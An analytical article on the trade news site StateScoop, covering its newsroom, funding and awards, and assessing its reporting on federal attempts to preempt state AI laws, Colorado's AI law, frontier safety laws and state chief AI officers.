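# StateScoop's coverage of state and local government AI policy

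## The outlet, its readers and its funding

StateScoop is an American news website that covers technology in state and local government, including cybersecurity, broadband, data privacy, online public services and artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI stories cover state laws, the rules that governments set for their own employees and the systems that agencies buy. StateScoop is a trade publication, a type of news outlet that serves people in one line of work and usually earns its money from advertisers who sell to them. Its readers are the officials who run government technology and the companies that supply them. Scoop News Group, a media company in Washington, D.C., owns the site.

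### Origins and newsroom

Scoop News Group grew out of FedScoop, a site about technology in the federal government that Goldy Kamali founded. In *Announcing StateScoop!*, Kamali described the new site as a "state and local companion to FedScoop". It would run its own features, pass on technology news from state governments, and offer videos, radio and events. StateScoop launched in 2013, according to its later letter introducing a redesigned website. The file name of the banner on Kamali's post begins with 2013_01, which suggests January. Events mattered to the business early on. FedScoop (2015) called itself a "tech media and events company" in a press release about a new editor.

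Scoop News Group now lists six brands: StateScoop, FedScoop, DefenseScoop (military technology), CyberScoop (cybersecurity), EdScoop (technology in higher education) and AIScoop (AI in the public sector).

Colin Wood is editor in chief of StateScoop and EdScoop. According to his FedScoop staff profile, *Colin Wood*, he has reported on government technology policy for more than a decade. Two reporters work under him. Sophia Fox-Sowell, formerly a multimedia producer at the technology site CNET, covers AI, cybersecurity and government regulation. Keely Quinlan, who came from local investigative reporting in Tennessee, covers privacy and digital government. She also writes about AI, and her StateScoop author page, *Keely Quinlan*, lists stories on Alabama's first chief AI officer and the Colorado attorney general's decision to delay enforcing that state's AI law.

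StateScoop is a small operation. In August 2026 its home page showed 17 news stories under its lead, recent and popular headings. Fox-Sowell wrote eight, Quinlan seven and Wood two. Three people cannot closely follow fifty legislatures and several thousand agencies, and one common kind of StateScoop article reports what another organization has just published. For instance, Fox-Sowell's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to date* (2026), published on December 3, relays an Aspen Policy Academy proposal for an AI-assisted tool that would help states find gaps in their policies.

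Most of the output is news stories of this sort, which the site also offers as audio in an automated voice and sends to subscribers in a daily newsletter. The site has sections for special reports, videos and events. Wood, Quinlan and Fox-Sowell host the Priorities Podcast, which comes out each Wednesday. StateScoop's *Chief AI officer role is 'part strategy, part operator, part change leader'*, the page for a May 2026 episode, presents an interview with Tai Phan, Oklahoma's first chief artificial intelligence and technology officer, and short summaries of the week's top stories. The podcast's description promises conversations with top executives from government and industry, so its guests include suppliers too.

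### Who reads it

StateScoop writes most clearly for state chief information officers (CIOs), who run their state governments' technology offices. These offices usually operate systems that many agencies share, such as networks and the state's main website. They also set security standards, plan the replacement of old software and have a say in what agencies buy. A CIO's power varies by state. Washington's CIO also directs the state's technology agency, as WaTech's *Washington State Wins Two NASCIO Awards, Named Finalist in Four Additional Categories* shows. Florida's CIO works across 35 agencies in a federated system, where agencies keep much of their own technology and the CIO tries to get them to build on a common plan. Large departments often have their own CIOs, as the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources do.

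StateScoop often reports on surveys by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), the professional body for state CIOs, founded in 1969. NASCIO also lobbies. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that its priorities for Congress included restoring a federal cybersecurity grant and preserving states' right to regulate AI. The association is therefore both a source of news for StateScoop and a party to the dispute over state AI regulation that StateScoop covers.

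Besides CIOs, StateScoop's readers include security chiefs, data and privacy officers, agency managers, city and county technology staff, and salespeople who want to meet these officials because the market is large. e.Republic, a rival publisher that sells research to suppliers, projects that state and local governments and education will be a $160.2 billion technology market in 2026. It also reports that suppliers' main difficulty is reaching the officials who make decisions, so a trade site that those officials read can sell valuable access to them.

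StateScoop's readership is hard to establish. Scoop News Group has claimed 2.0 million "monthly unique engagements" for the site. The figure comes from the *About Us* page of WorkScoop, a sister site about the government workforce that is no longer among the company's six brands. The page is undated but probably not recent, because it does not list AIScoop and it describes what DefenseScoop "will deliver", which suggests that DefenseScoop was new at the time.

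That number counts engagements, not readers. In publishing, an engagement can be any interaction that a company records, such as a page visit, an opened newsletter, a video play or a click on social media. The WorkScoop page does not define the term. An official who opens the newsletter on a computer and later follows a link on a phone might be counted twice or more, since "unique" often means that repeats are removed only within one channel or device.

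The figure also does not show whether StateScoop has more readers than Government Technology, its older competitor, because it counts monthly engagements rather than yearly visitors. Government Technology has more than 4.5 million unique visitors a year and more than 93,000 newsletter subscribers, according to its owner, e.Republic.

### Who pays for it

StateScoop's stories are free to read. Companies that want to reach its readers fund the site, most simply by buying advertisements. Its pages have advertising space and a link for prospective buyers, whom Scoop News Group urges to "Meet your customers and prospects where they are".

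Events are a second source of income. The company brings officials and suppliers together at conferences and receptions, and sponsors pay to take part under their own names. FedScoop's *Goldy Kamali*, a profile from the Obama years, describes regular VIP gatherings of this kind and lists companies for which Kamali had done client work, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Dell and Salesforce. Kamali, the company's founder, knew the suppliers' side of the market from earlier jobs in technology sales and then at the American Electronics Association, an industry trade body. The company has offered suppliers marketing help as well as advertising space.

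The third source is sponsored content: articles, podcasts or reports that a client pays for and helps to shape, made by a subsidiary called SNG Content Studio. In a notice attached to such articles on EdScoop, Scoop News Group says that they follow the "journalistic style and standards" of its publications, that it produced them separately from its editorial department, and that the sponsor paid and was consulted. By this account, Wood's reporters do not write them. But the articles, as described, also resemble the journalism beside them, which is a large part of what the sponsor is buying. A reader who misses the label could mistake a supplier's message for a news story.

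The company's sales pages list no revenue figures, so the share from each of the three sources is unknown. Those shares affect how much pressure the newsroom might face, because a site with many small advertisers can risk annoying one of them more easily than a site with a few large event sponsors can.

### The StateScoop 50 awards

StateScoop also gives annual awards, the StateScoop 50, to people and projects in state government technology. In 2026, the awards' 13th year, members of the field submitted hundreds of nominations, StateScoop cut the list to nearly 140 finalists, and readers voted online from March 30 to May 8. StateScoop (2026) reported more than 1.5 million votes. The 50 winners were 15 state executives (including 11 state CIOs), 14 other state leaders, nine projects and 12 company executives. StateScoop planned to present the awards at a reception during NASCIO's annual conference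 in San Diego.

The vote total is a poor measure of how many people took part. In *StateScoop 50 Awards voting open through April 10* (2026), a notice written before StateScoop extended the deadline, the Virginia IT Agency told supporters they could vote "as many times and as often as you'd like". The notice listed six officials and one project as nominees, and two of the officials and the project won. Under such rules, a prize at least partly reflects how hard an agency campaigned for it.

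Governments still value the prizes. *State of Missouri Receives Five StateScoop 50 Awards*, a press release from Governor Mike Parson's office, announced five wins in one year and said no other state had won as many in the government categories. The winners included the state's chief information security officer and two senior officials recognized partly for their technology planning. Suppliers also publicize the awards. World Wide Technology, which sells technology services to governments, republished Scoop News Group's *Announcing the winners of the 2025 StateScoop 50 Awards* (2025) on its website.

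The awards are also a commercial product. On the contest's page, StateScoop (2026) invites companies to sponsor the awards "and other editorial programs" and gives the sales department's address. The awards also affect the newsroom's work, since StateScoop (2025) promised that year's winners a place on the Priorities Podcast, which the editor and both reporters host.

### Possible conflicts of interest

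Suppliers pay Scoop News Group and also appear in StateScoop's news, as contractors or for research they have written. Officials answer reporters' questions and also receive StateScoop awards, which their governors then publicize. A reporter with a damaging story about a state's technology office might have to weigh the loss of a source, and an editor might worry about a sponsor. Much of the trade press has similar conflicts of interest, but the awards add to StateScoop's because they commit it to praising by name the officials whose work its reporters are supposed to examine.

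An example from 2026 shows how close these roles can be. Joshua Verville of General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a government contractor, was one of the 12 company executives who won awards that year. In September, about three months after the winners were due to be announced, StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) covered a joint report by GDIT and NASCIO on the security of critical infrastructure. The sequence does not show that the award influenced the story. StateScoop would probably have covered the report whoever the co-author was, because state CIOs are its core readers and NASCIO is their association. Readers should still know that a company with products to sell to states helped write the findings.

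Five of the 12 companies whose executives won in 2026 (Dell, Google, Intel, Salesforce and SAP) also appear on Kamali's old client list. The overlap is weak evidence of anything, because the list is about a decade old and these are some of the world's largest technology companies. Some of them would be expected to win a government technology contest at some point.

The company's clearest stated safeguard against these risks is the separation of SNG Content Studio from the editorial department, but this promise covers sponsored articles, not awards or events. Readers choose the award winners by vote, which is only a partial safeguard because StateScoop still chooses the finalists. Scoop News Group also describes its journalism as accurate and fair, but this is a statement of intent and hard to check.

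Media Bias/Fact Check's *FedScoop* rates StateScoop's sister site "least biased" and its factual reporting "high". These ratings are of limited use here because they cover another publication, and the "least biased" label measures political slant, not whether a newsroom is lenient toward its advertisers.

The stories themselves are better evidence. The August 2026 home page included stories on the backlash against Flock, a maker of license plate readers, and on a NASCIO survey in which states admitted they were struggling to make their digital services accessible. These show that StateScoop publishes some news unwelcome to companies or officials, but not whether it treats sponsors and other companies alike. Determining that would require a list of sponsors and a comparison of the coverage each group receives. Without that comparison, the funding doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to check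 StateScoop's articles against the documents behind them.

### The main rivals

Government Technology covers the same field and names CIOs, technology managers and procurement executives among its readers. Its owner, e.Republic, lists 18 editorial staff, while StateScoop's home page shows three bylines. The rest of e.Republic's business looks similar to that of StateScoop's publisher. It runs 110 events a year, sells suppliers a research service for finding sales opportunities, and gives awards, including an "AI 50" for people and organizations that apply AI in government, education and civic work.

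Route Fifty, the other main competitor, belongs to GovExec, which publishes for government leaders and contractors. A private equity firm took control of GovExec from Atlantic Media (*Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group*, 2020). GovExec (2024) later announced that it had merged Route Fifty's editorial team with that of Nextgov/FCW, its federal technology title, and said that readers wanted more on how states and cities use technology. Route Fifty still publishes under its own name. In October it ran Levinson's (2026) *How state and local governments are celebrating Digital Inclusion Week*, which covered AI's role in efforts to widen digital access.

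A reader who compares StateScoop with either rival gets a second newsroom's account of a law or a contract, but from an outlet with the same business model. GovExec (2026) describes itself as a "sales and marketing intelligence company", and it sells that intelligence to contractors in the same trade as StateScoop's sponsors.

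## Reporting on state AI laws and federal attempts to override them

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by passing a federal law on the same subject. Since 2025, the Trump administration, some Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have pushed to preempt state AI laws so that companies would follow one national set of rules. State officials of both parties have resisted. StateScoop's readers work for the governments whose laws could be overridden, and the site has covered the dispute from the start.

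### Two failed attempts in Congress

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that House Republican leaders wanted to add a temporary ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had told Punchbowl News about the plan two days earlier. Quinlan gave the most space to Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, who doubted the plan would pass and blamed it partly on technology companies' lobbying. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the plan a "poison pill". Quinlan drew the case for preemption from President Trump's social media post calling for "one Federal Standard" and Senator Ted Cruz's earlier argument that state rules would hold back the market.

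Quinlan also recalled the first attempt, earlier that year, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a 10-year ban on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote count is correct, but "10-year ban" describes the House's version better than the Senate's. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, senators led by Cruz had rewritten the House's ban to comply with Senate rules on budget bills. Their first version was a "temporary pause" that states would have to observe to stay eligible for extra federal broadband money. The difference matters because the administration later used broadband money in the same way.

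Her story was more useful on what would come next, reporting that FedScoop had seen a draft executive order that would create a task force to sue states and would restrict funding for those with "onerous" AI laws. StateScoop's readers therefore knew the main points of Trump's order three weeks before he signed it.

The defense bill came out on December 7 without a moratorium on state AI laws. The next morning, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" executive order instead. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) covered both events and stated in its summary line that the order "would do the same" as the moratorium. Roll Call (2025) was more careful, noting that Trump's post left unclear whether the order would try to preempt state laws at all. StateScoop addressed the legal question only in its last paragraph, where Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology,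 a nonprofit, said that only Congress can preempt state law and that no executive order can change that. The story also quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who called the moratorium "a subsidy to Big Tech".

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text of the order, consists of instructions to federal officials. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

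As far as federal law allows, states on that list would lose the money left over from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program after paying for their new networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, a story on the defense bill, put the leftover money at $21 billion across all states and territories. Other federal agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state to pass no conflicting AI law, or to promise not to enforce one while the grant lasts.

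Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. He asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

None of this repeals a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but that means the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. A state attorney general does not work for the president, and can go on enforcing a state law until Congress displaces it or a court blocks it. Trump's own text is consistent with this. He wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and he told two advisers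 to draft the legislation that would preempt state laws. (The draft was to spare some areas, including child safety and states' own purchasing and use of AI.)

StateScoop has nonetheless described the order as a ban. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), which covers the state's new office for enforcing its AI laws, referred to Trump's order "banning states from enforcing their laws regulating artificial intelligence". The story ran on November 18, 2026, almost a year after StateScoop published Hall's explanation.

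Other newsrooms had already made the same mistake. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), published the day after the signing, criticized headlines across major outlets that said Trump was blocking states from passing AI laws. The word "ban" conveys some of the pressure on states. A state that needed a grant badly enough might agree not to enforce its law, and its residents would get no more protection than if the law did not exist. But that would be the state's choice, and another state could refuse.

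Two accounts by other outlets were clearer about how the order works. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* said outright that the White House can't preempt state regulation because that is Congress's job. It quoted Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, promising to meet the administration in court. Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* also opened by calling the order preemption, but it went on to explain the task force and the broadband condition. It quoted both critics and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that welcomed the order.

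Route Fifty made a different error, reporting that some state laws "are exempt from federal preemption", including those on child safety and state purchasing. The order's exemptions limit only the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft, not the lawsuits or the grant conditions. Route Fifty also listed permitting reform for data centers as exempt, but the order specifically leaves general permitting reforms out of the exemption. The article could have led officials in states with child safety laws to think those laws were better protected than they were. The order is short enough for officials to read themselves (the White House's audio version lasts under eight minutes).

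Congress again considered overriding state AI laws in 2026. In early June, Kelley (2026) described a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* covered the draft later that month by reporting on a letter from state legislators who opposed it. In November, Fox-Sowell wrote that the draft was still awaiting formal introduction and linked to FedScoop for the bill itself. This is a reasonable way for sister sites to divide the work, but someone who reads only StateScoop will learn more about the objections than about the proposal.

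StateScoop's stories on preemption generally lean toward its opponents. They quote advocacy groups and state politicians at length, while supporters' arguments appear mostly through Trump's posts. If sponsors were shaping this coverage, it would probably give the technology industry's arguments more room. The site's audience of state officials is a more likely influence.

### Colorado's law, from passage to replacement

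The only state law that Trump criticized in the order was Colorado's. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, on May 17, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. It required developers and deployers, who use the systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race.

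Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact and review it every year. They also had to tell consumers about the system and let them appeal a bad outcome, with human review where feasible. A deployer that met these requirements gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

These duties were to take effect on February 1, 2026, but companies objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which reproduces the court docket, lists six constitutional claims. xAI argued, among other things, that the law forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects like racial justice, and objected that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The United States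 joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, arguing that the law was itself discriminatory because it pushed companies to take race into account.

StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that Attorney General Philip Weiser did not intend to enforce the law until the state had finished writing rules for it, and that Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly asked the court for a pause. It quoted their motion at length and again quoted Hall, who said the delay could harm Coloradans. The docket confirms StateScoop's dates.

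But StateScoop left out xAI's legal arguments and mentioned the Justice Department only as a party to the motion. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) identified the department's involvement as the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI. That was arguably the bigger story, because StateScoop had been reporting the threat of such lawsuits since the previous November. Fortune (2026) also missed it, reporting in June that there was no sign the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money from a state. The claim about court action was seven weeks out of date.

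The court's pause was also broader than the one StateScoop described. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, barred Weiser from penalizing or even investigating any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a future motion by xAI for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. xAI must file the motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

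Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced SB 24-205 before the older law's main duties took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on May 1, both chambers had agreed on a final text by May 12, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. Only one senator and six representatives voted against it. The table draws on the two official summaries and on a law firm's comparison, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

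| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences such decisions |
| Discrimination | A new duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Risk program, impact assessment and annual review | Yes | No |
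| Notice to consumers | Yes | Yes |
| After a bad outcome | Explanation, correction of data, human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Duties begin | June 30, 2026 (after a delay) | January 1, 2027 |

The new law covers some older scoring software that the first one might have missed, but it requires much less of companies. It is also unlikely to be enforced much at first. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules. If the rules are adopted that day, xAI has until January 29 to file its motion, and the court then has no deadline to decide it. Companies will have to comply with the law in the meantime, but unless the court changes Chung's order, Colorado can never penalize them for violations during that period.

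StateScoop appears not to have reported that SB 26-189, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026, replaced the 2024 act. On June 20, StateScoop's *Colorado* page listed nothing between the April story and one about 170 layoffs at the state's technology office. A story could exist without the Colorado label, but anyone who followed the law through that page would have thought in June that the 2024 act was still in place and on hold. Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) covered the replacement while it was still a bill.

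On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC proposed the policy statement that Trump's order had called for. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency argued that even Colorado's new, weaker law may conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices, because fear of liability could push developers to alter what their models produce. This is the agency's interpretation of an old statute, and a court would have to agree with it before striking down Colorado's law.

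Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that opponents of a federal override were still making this argument in late November. EPIC's claim about presidents is strong, but its claim about agencies is easier to dispute because a valid federal regulation can override state law.

### Safety laws in California, Illinois and New York

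Another group of state laws applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both from 2025, require these companies to adopt safety frameworks, assess the most serious risks and report dangerous incidents to the state. In autumn 2026, StateScoop covered the next step, finding someone to check what the companies say.

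*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) covers two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Fox-Sowell took these descriptions from Newsom's office and quoted only Newsom and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, both from written statements.

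The story leaves unclear whether California requires developers to hire an auditor, the point companies would care about most. Fox-Sowell referred to "California's new audit requirements", but the two laws, as she described them, regulate auditors without saying who must use one. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Pritzker signed in July, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. If both descriptions are right, Illinois went further than California, which has only the beginnings of a system for vetting auditors. Later in September, Newsom ordered state officials to speed up California's audit system and look into further requirements for frontier developers.

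Fox-Sowell reported in November that New York Attorney General Letitia James had announced a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on November 17. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also help enforce laws on harmful intimate images and on chatbots, including one that requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The unit will propose policy and lend technical expertise to other investigations in James's office.

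Fox-Sowell named the unit's head, Cristy Phillips, but did not report its staff size or budget. Those figures would help readers judge how much enforcement to expect, since a few lawyers would struggle to examine the safety practices of the largest AI companies. As in the California story, the only official she quoted on the plan was the one who announced it.

### The laws StateScoop follows

These laws are a small and unusual part of what states pass. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy center at New York University, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. So the order did not stop states from legislating, though it may have discouraged some. He found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money a state stood to lose.

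The largest group in the 2026 count was 14 laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Eight of these passed in states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. Nebraska and Connecticut regulated prices that companies adjust with AI. Babwah Brennen separately counted 28 laws on data centers.

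Frontier safety made up little of the count by July. Connecticut had passed protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Illinois's bill was still waiting for Pritzker's signature. The Illinois and California laws in Fox-Sowell's September story all came after the count closed, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act date from the year before. Of the main laws discussed above, only Colorado's SB 26-189 falls within the count's period, and StateScoop seems to have missed it.

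These articles favor large Democratic states and laws aimed at the biggest AI companies. A handful of articles can't show what StateScoop neglected over a year, though, and it may well have covered chatbot or insurance laws in other stories. California in particular is worth watching. In a story on Newsom's May order about AI and jobs, Fox-Sowell cited a Forbes report that 32 of the world's top 50 generative AI companies are based there, so its rules affect products that every state buys. But an insurance regulator in Nebraska would probably learn more from Iowa's new law than from another story about Newsom.

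## Reporting on agencies' AI rules and the officials in charge

States also write AI use policies, which govern how their own agencies and employees may use the technology. These policies apply to a caseworker who asks ChatGPT to summarize interview notes, whereas the laws on frontier developers apply to the companies that build such tools. StateScoop's core readers write and carry out these policies, so its stories about them are probably more useful to those readers than more coverage of the fight in Congress.

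### How an AI use policy works

Most policies begin with the tools and data that employees may use. Alabama has a generative AI acceptable use policy and a separate AI governance policy. In StateScoop's *AI guardrails should be dynamic, evolving, says Alabama's AI chief* (2026), Aaron Wright, the state's chief AI officer, said the policies emphasize approved tools, responsible handling of data and clear limits on use. The data rules matter because an employee who pastes a resident's medical history into a free chatbot gives it to a company that may have no contract with the state. Georgia called its August 2025 guidelines "Red Light, Green Light" and said tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were already showing up across state government.

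A bigger project usually needs a review. Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility. The agency describes its plan to a central office or committee, which asks what data the chatbot will use, whom a wrong answer could harm and whether a person will check its work. The reviewers can approve the plan, attach conditions or refuse it. Digital Government Hub's *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance* (2025) also describes roles for purchasing chiefs, who develop ways for agencies to monitor their contracts, and finance officers, who oversee the comparison of costs and benefits. At an event described in the Center for Journalism, Media and Democracy's *Inside Seattle's approach to AI*, a city privacy manager said Seattle's review process grew out of its existing privacy work.

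Many governments also keep an inventory of the AI systems they use, since officials can't apply a new rule to systems they don't know about. In a 2024 survey that StateScoop covered, 67% of respondents said their state had made one. An inventory's accuracy depends on what agencies report, and they first have to decide what counts as AI. Suppliers add AI features to software that an agency bought years ago, and plenty of older software makes automatic decisions. A bill published by the New York State Senate excludes calculators, spell checkers and spreadsheets from its definition of automated decision-making unless they materially affect people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare, so a spreadsheet that determines who loses a benefit could still count.

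Many states borrow from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, for their overall method. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the benefits chatbot, the agency would first decide who is responsible for the system (govern). It would then identify which applicants will use the chatbot and how a wrong answer could harm them (map). Next it would test the chatbot, perhaps on a few hundred real questions in English and Spanish, to see how often it fails in each language (measure). Then it would fix the chatbot, restrict it to simple questions or drop it (manage), and it would repeat the tests after launch.

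The NIST framework sets no maximum error rate and bans no particular use, so two states could both follow it and one could approve a chatbot that the other rejects. It works well as a checklist, but a state that claims to follow it has told the public little about how strict its rules are.

### NASCIO's survey of AI officers

On November 17, 2026, NASCIO published a survey of the officials who direct AI in 33 states and territories. StateScoop covered it the same day in Fox-Sowell's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

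Two of the main figures come from NASCIO's own national count, not from the survey answers. NASCIO found that at least 46 states have someone tasked with directing AI, and 25 have someone with AI in their title. It contrasted these numbers with 2023, when fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. Comparing the 2023 figure with the 46 exaggerates the growth, because the 46 include states where the person directing AI has no such title. The share of states with an AI title still rose quickly, from under a fifth to half in three years.

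Even 25 probably overstates the number of full-time AI chiefs. Tai Phan is Oklahoma's chief AI and technology officer, and Georgia added the AI role to its chief digital officer's existing job. Fox-Sowell's opening statement that states are "rapidly creating dedicated leadership roles" was therefore too generous in calling the roles "dedicated".

The other figures come from officials' answers. Fox-Sowell gave them as percentages, without saying how many people answered each question. That number can't always have been 33. The share of officials who can set statewide policy alone was 44%, but 14 of 33 is 42% and 15 of 33 is 45%. For each percentage, the table shows the largest group, up to 33, that could have produced it with ordinary rounding. The actual groups could be smaller.

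| Answer | Share in StateScoop | Largest group that fits |
|---|---|---|
| First person to hold the role as now defined | 76% | 25 of 33 |
| Has jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies | 72% | 23 of 32 |
| Can set statewide AI policy alone | 44% | 14 of 32 |
| Shares that power with another body | 16% | 5 of 32 |
| State has AI policies or guidance | 97% | 32 of 33 |
| Agencies can submit proposed uses for review | 83% | 25 of 30 |
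| State has no dedicated AI budget | 56% | 18 of 32 |
| Too few staff is among the biggest challenges | 75% | 24 of 32 |

Most of these officials cover every executive agency, but fewer than half can set policy alone, and Fox-Sowell reported that only just over half can enforce it. If an officer without enforcement power advises a transportation department to test its software, the department can decline. State CIOs created most of the positions by directive, rather than through a law or a governor's order, so a later CIO could presumably rewrite or abolish them just as easily.

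NASCIO recommended that chief AI officers get "full authority to establish and enforce enterprise AI standards", which it said would reduce the burden on agencies. Agencies might disagree, because in a federated state like Florida the change would move a lot of power from them to a central office, which could become a bottleneck if it had few staff. NASCIO represents the CIOs who created most of these jobs, so its recommendation would also tend to strengthen its members' offices.

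Fox-Sowell also cited NASCIO's 2026 survey of state CIOs, in which 78% said they had an AI governance framework, up from 65% in 2025. She didn't explain why this is so far below the 97% with policies or guidance. Different people answered the two surveys, and guidance is easier to produce than a framework, since a short memo telling staff to be careful with chatbots would count. Some states probably have written rules but no working system for applying them.

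An AI officer knows whether the job comes with its own budget or the power to issue a standard, but may not know whether agencies follow the rules, since an office that uses an unapproved tool has little reason to report it. Officials' complaints about staffing are believable but hard to weigh, because the head of almost any public office would like more people. StateScoop's *State tech officials want more supporting AI roles, report shows* describes more specific requests, from a report by the nonprofit Govern for America in which chief AI officers asked for AI directors, product managers and policy managers.

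An AI officer without a dedicated budget may still be able to spend from the technology office's general funds. At least 13 of the 46 states with someone directing AI did not take part in the survey, so the percentages may not represent the whole country.

An April assessment by Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government digital services, gives a better idea of how far the work has gone. The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) reported that states had made broad progress in getting ready and were rapidly adding pilots, but few had expanded their projects and large-scale results were rare. It put appointing an AI leader in the first stage, readiness, so by that measure most of what NASCIO counted is preparation.

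### How StateScoop covers new AI officers

According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the position of chief AI officer in federal agencies to ensure that the agencies bought and used AI responsibly. States then adopted the title without agreeing on what powers should come with it.

Illinois's chief AI officer has one of the stronger mandates, at least on paper. State officials created the job in 2025 to be the "principal executive and policy authority" for AI and machine learning, according to GovTech's *Illinois' First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026), which covers Kader Sakkaria's appointment. The New York bill would go further in one respect by creating an Office of Artificial Intelligence by law. The governor would appoint its head with the state Senate's consent, so a CIO could not quietly abolish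 the post.

StateScoop's report on Alabama is typical of its coverage of these appointments. In *Alabama names state's first chief AI officer* (2026), Quinlan reported on April 27 that the state had promoted Wright, its director of application development, to the job. She credited Government Technology with the news and said state officials had not responded to her requests to verify the details. This was careful, but it left her little to report beyond Wright's career and the history of a task force that Governor Kay Ivey had created in 2024. Government Technology's *Alabama Names Its First Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* quoted Wright as saying the position would provide "a dedicated point of focus" for the state's AI work.

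Quinlan interviewed Wright by email two weeks later. Wright planned to expand training, continue giving staff access to approved tools and work with agencies to find uses worth expanding. He named shorter waiting times and better service as signs of success and said the state was still refining how to measure them. The interview is useful for understanding his plans but doesn't cover whether he can set policy alone, how many people work for him or what he can spend. NASCIO would ask AI officers much the same questions that year, and any new officer should be able to answer them. Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, the state's page on the job, describes Wright as working with agencies to strengthen governance, which suggests he relies more on persuasion than on the power to give orders.

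Two weeks was too soon to expect results. But Quinlan's first story reported the task force's finding that almost a quarter of Alabama's agencies were already using generative AI, which is a good baseline for a later story. After a year, a reporter could ask how many agencies use it now, how many of those uses someone has reviewed, and whether waiting times have fallen anywhere.

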